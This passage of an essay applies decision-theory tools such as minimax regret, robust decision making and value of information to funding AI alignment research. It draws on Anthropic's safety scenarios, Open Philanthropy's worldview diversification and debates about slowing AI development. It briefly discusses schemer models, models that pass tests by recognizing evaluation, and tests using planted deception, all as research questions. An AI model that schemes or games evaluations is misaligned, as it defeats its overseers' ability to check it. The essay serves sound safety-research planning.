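Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule needs no probabilities. The funder finds each choice's largest regret and picks the choice where this is smallest, which in the table is the even split. However, an option nobody picks can change the decision. Say the first quarter of the budget adds 4 to a project's payoff, the second adds 3, the third 2 and the last 1, which gives the 7 and 10 in the table. Giving X three quarters then yields 9 in world 1 and 4 in world 2. Its largest regret is 6, so the even split still wins with 3. Now add a bolder project that would yield 16 in world 1 and nothing in world 2. Its largest regret is 10, so the funder gives it nothing, but it raises the even split's largest regret to 9 and the uneven split's to only 7. The funder should therefore move money from Y to X.

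Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed robust decision making, which is more a procedure than a rule. Analysts use a computer model to see how a plan performs in thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions under which it does badly, and then try to improve it. They ask only at the end how probable those conditions would have to be for another plan to be better. In the funding example, this gives the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, and funders only have to say whether p lies between them.

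Water agencies in the western United States have used the procedure to plan for climate change. The procedure takes a lot of work, somebody has to decide what counts as doing badly, and a plan that is acceptable in most futures may not be the best in any of them. Water planners can simulate rainfall and demand, but nobody has a comparable model of how training might produce a schemer.

### Portfolios in practice

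Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described a research portfolio for three scenarios without assigning a probability to any of them. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as RLHF are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control systems much more capable than people, so nobody should build them.

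Anthropic's argument for concentrating on the intermediate scenario was about payoffs, since it expected safety research to make the most difference there. The intermediate scenario also contained a choice like the one between X and Y. Anthropic expected improvements to existing training methods to achieve a lot in the easier versions of the scenario and thought interpretability might be the most promising approach in the harder ones.

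Anthropic's plan for the pessimistic scenario was to gather evidence that safety techniques don't work and raise the alarm. It added that it should always act as if it might be in this scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Although this rule resembles maxmin, Anthropic must in effect have given the other scenarios some weight, because it kept building advanced models. A company that considered only the worst case would presumably have stopped, since building them is the mistake in the pessimistic scenario.

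Anthropic staff still take the harder scenarios seriously. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers current models fairly well aligned but sees little evidence that rules out the problem becoming much harder later. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher there, describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

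Anthropic's chief executive now wants to slow down, and in September he argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This makes continued development the default, whereas in 2023 the company's default was to allow for the worst until it had evidence that it could stop doing so. The two statements may still be compatible.

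Slowing down is a compromise between racing and pausing, and people disagree about how much it would help. In December, the forecaster Eli Lifland replied to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He expects making the risk very small to take many years of slowdown, so he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. If Amodei is right about the time needed, a moderate slowdown may work almost as well as a long pause, but if Lifland is right, it may achieve much less. Both still agree that AI companies should go more slowly than they are now.

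Developers can also plan as if any model might be scheming. This limits the damage if N is false, and nobody has to agree on how probable N is.

Philanthropists have faced the same problem with moral questions. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, would put substantial money behind several worldviews at once. For example, some people think chickens have almost no moral significance compared with humans, while others think they matter at least 1% to 10% as much, and these views favour very different grants.

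Karnofsky based his case on strong uncertainty about which worldview is right and on diminishing returns, the same conditions that make the split best in the funding example. Supporting several causes also lets a funder build expertise in each, which is useful if its views change. His case did not rest on a fear of failure. According to *Worldview diversification*, an investor has special reasons to fear bankruptcy, but a philanthropist who does no good suffers no comparable penalty, so Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral.

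Open Philanthropy also argued that people with different values would probably agree to diversify if they had to choose a policy before knowing which of them would control the money. In the funding example, two funders with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 could toss a coin for the whole budget. Each would expect a payoff of 8 after winning and 2 after losing, or 5 on average. If they split the budget instead, each would expect 7. With constant returns, the split would also give each of them 5, so they would gain nothing by agreeing to it.

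### Do the disputed weights come back?

The coin toss treats both funders equally, but a real funder has to decide how much each view deserves. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed dividing money into "buckets" for different worldviews. The size of each bucket depended partly on the credence in that worldview, how much was at stake if it was true, and fairness agreements between worldviews. Open Philanthropy therefore still had to use credences, but a small change in one would move some of the money instead of all of it.

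The same happens in the funding example once the funder can divide the budget into quarters.

| Share of the budget for X | World 1 | World 2 | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 0 | above 0.8 |
| Three quarters | 9 | 4 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Half | 7 | 7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| One quarter | 4 | 9 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| None | 0 | 10 | below 0.2 |

The funders at 35% and 65% agreed when an even split was the only compromise. Now the first wants to give X a quarter of the money and the second wants to give it three quarters. Each expects 7.25 from their preferred split and 7 from an even one, so neither would lose much by settling for that.

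The payoffs also contain judgements that affect the choice just as probabilities do. Suppose success in world 1 is worth twice as much, so that X pays 20 there and the even split pays 14. With the original three choices, the split is now best only when p is between about 0.18 and 0.54, and a funder who puts p at 60% should put everything into X. Doubling every payoff in world 1 has the same effect on the choice as doubling the odds of world 1. A funder who refuses to state a probability but chooses the payoffs freely can therefore get any ranking of X and Y that a probability would give.

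People may also disagree about diminishing returns. If the split yields 9, it is best for any p from 0.1 to 0.9, but if it yields 6, it is best only for p from 0.4 to 0.6. This disagreement should be easier to settle than one about N, because a funder can look at what earlier grants achieved and how many good researchers still lack money.

Choosing which worlds to list also takes judgement. In a third world, where neither N nor I holds, all three choices have a payoff of zero. Adding this world doesn't change their order by expected payoff or their largest regrets, but a funder who compared only the worst payoff for each choice would find them tied at zero. A funder who leaves it out treats it as impossible without giving a reason, and overlooks any project that would help only there, such as preparing to halt AI development.

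Developers can affect which world they end up in, because whether N is true depends partly on how they train the model. Amodei likewise objects to picturing AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. Worlds 1 and 2 should therefore describe facts that the funder's choice won't change, such as how strongly a particular kind of training favours scheming.

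A research portfolio can include many approaches and still depend on probabilities, as Hubinger's does. In early 2024 he estimated the chance that each of three kinds of training would cause catastrophic problems by producing misaligned models: 5–10% for training on text alone, 10–15% for later training that brings out a misaligned character, and 20–25% for training on long tasks that reward gaining influence. By late 2025 he had lowered the first estimate to 1–5%, and he wanted the next experiments to focus on the third kind of training. Someone with different probabilities could support all the same research but start with a different part of it.

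### When is a test worth paying for?

Funders who can't agree on p might pay for research to learn more about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's study measured the value of information by how far the answer to a question would move someone's probability. A funder instead needs to know how much the answer would improve their choice.

A perfect test would reveal which world is real before anyone spent the money, so the funder could always get 10. With the original three choices, the test is worth at most 10 minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it.

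| Funder's p | Choice without the test | Its expected payoff | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Back Y | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | Split | 7 | 3 |
| 0.8 | Back X | 8 | 2 |
| 0.95 | Back X | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The test is worth 2 to both the funder at 0.2 and the funder at 0.8, although they expect opposite results. Each thinks it will probably confirm their view, but values the one-in-five chance that it will stop them from wasting the whole budget. If each had a budget of this size, they could share the cost of a test that neither would pay for alone.

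An imperfect test is worth something only if at least one result would change what the funder does. Suppose the test gives the right answer 60% of the time. A funder who starts at a probability of 0.5 would move to 0.6 or 0.4 and split the money in either case, so the test is worth nothing to that funder. It would have to be right more than 70% of the time to change that decision.

People who read a test differently can also value it differently. Take the earlier optimist (5% for scheming, and a 30% chance that a schemer passes the test) and pessimist (80% and 90%), who are choosing between RLHF and a rival that scores 0.50. The optimist would switch to the rival after a failed test. The optimist gives this a 3.5% chance, so the test raises the expected score by 0.035 × 0.50, or about 0.018. The pessimist would choose the rival whatever the result, so the test has no value to them, and the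 optimist has more reason to fund it despite being less worried about scheming.

The pessimist would value a harder test. A pass would make RLHF the better choice only if it raised the probability of N above 0.50/0.6, or about 83%, which requires a test that a schemer would pass less than 5% of the time. Such a test is difficult to build because models may recognize that they are being evaluated. For I, funders could more easily agree to pay for trials of a tool on models with planted deception, provided they decide beforehand what detection rates would lead them to give interpretability more or less money.

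Experiments have to be able to influence funders whichever way they turn out. Hubinger wants more experiments on deliberately misaligned models, partly because such experiments could produce evidence that the hard problems are real and so persuade others to invest. A reader of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* replied that good experiments should also be able to show that the problems are not real. If only one result would influence funders, people who expect the other have little reason to contribute.

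Someone with a single prior never expects free information to make a choice worse on average. I. J. Good proved a result of this kind in 1967, but it can fail for someone who acts on a set of priors. In the earlier example of dilation, a test turned RLHF's score of 0.45 into a range of 0.39 to 0.53. If a rival scores 0.42, a maxmin developer chooses RLHF before the test and the rival after it, whatever the result. A developer who foresaw this would pay to prevent the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bradley and Steele have argued for keeping part of Good's result despite such cases.

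Waiting can be worthwhile when it gives researchers time to learn something that would change a decision. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were not capable of significant deception and could not act coherently as agents. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models a rich source of evidence about how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so he expects researchers to learn much more from the same delay now.
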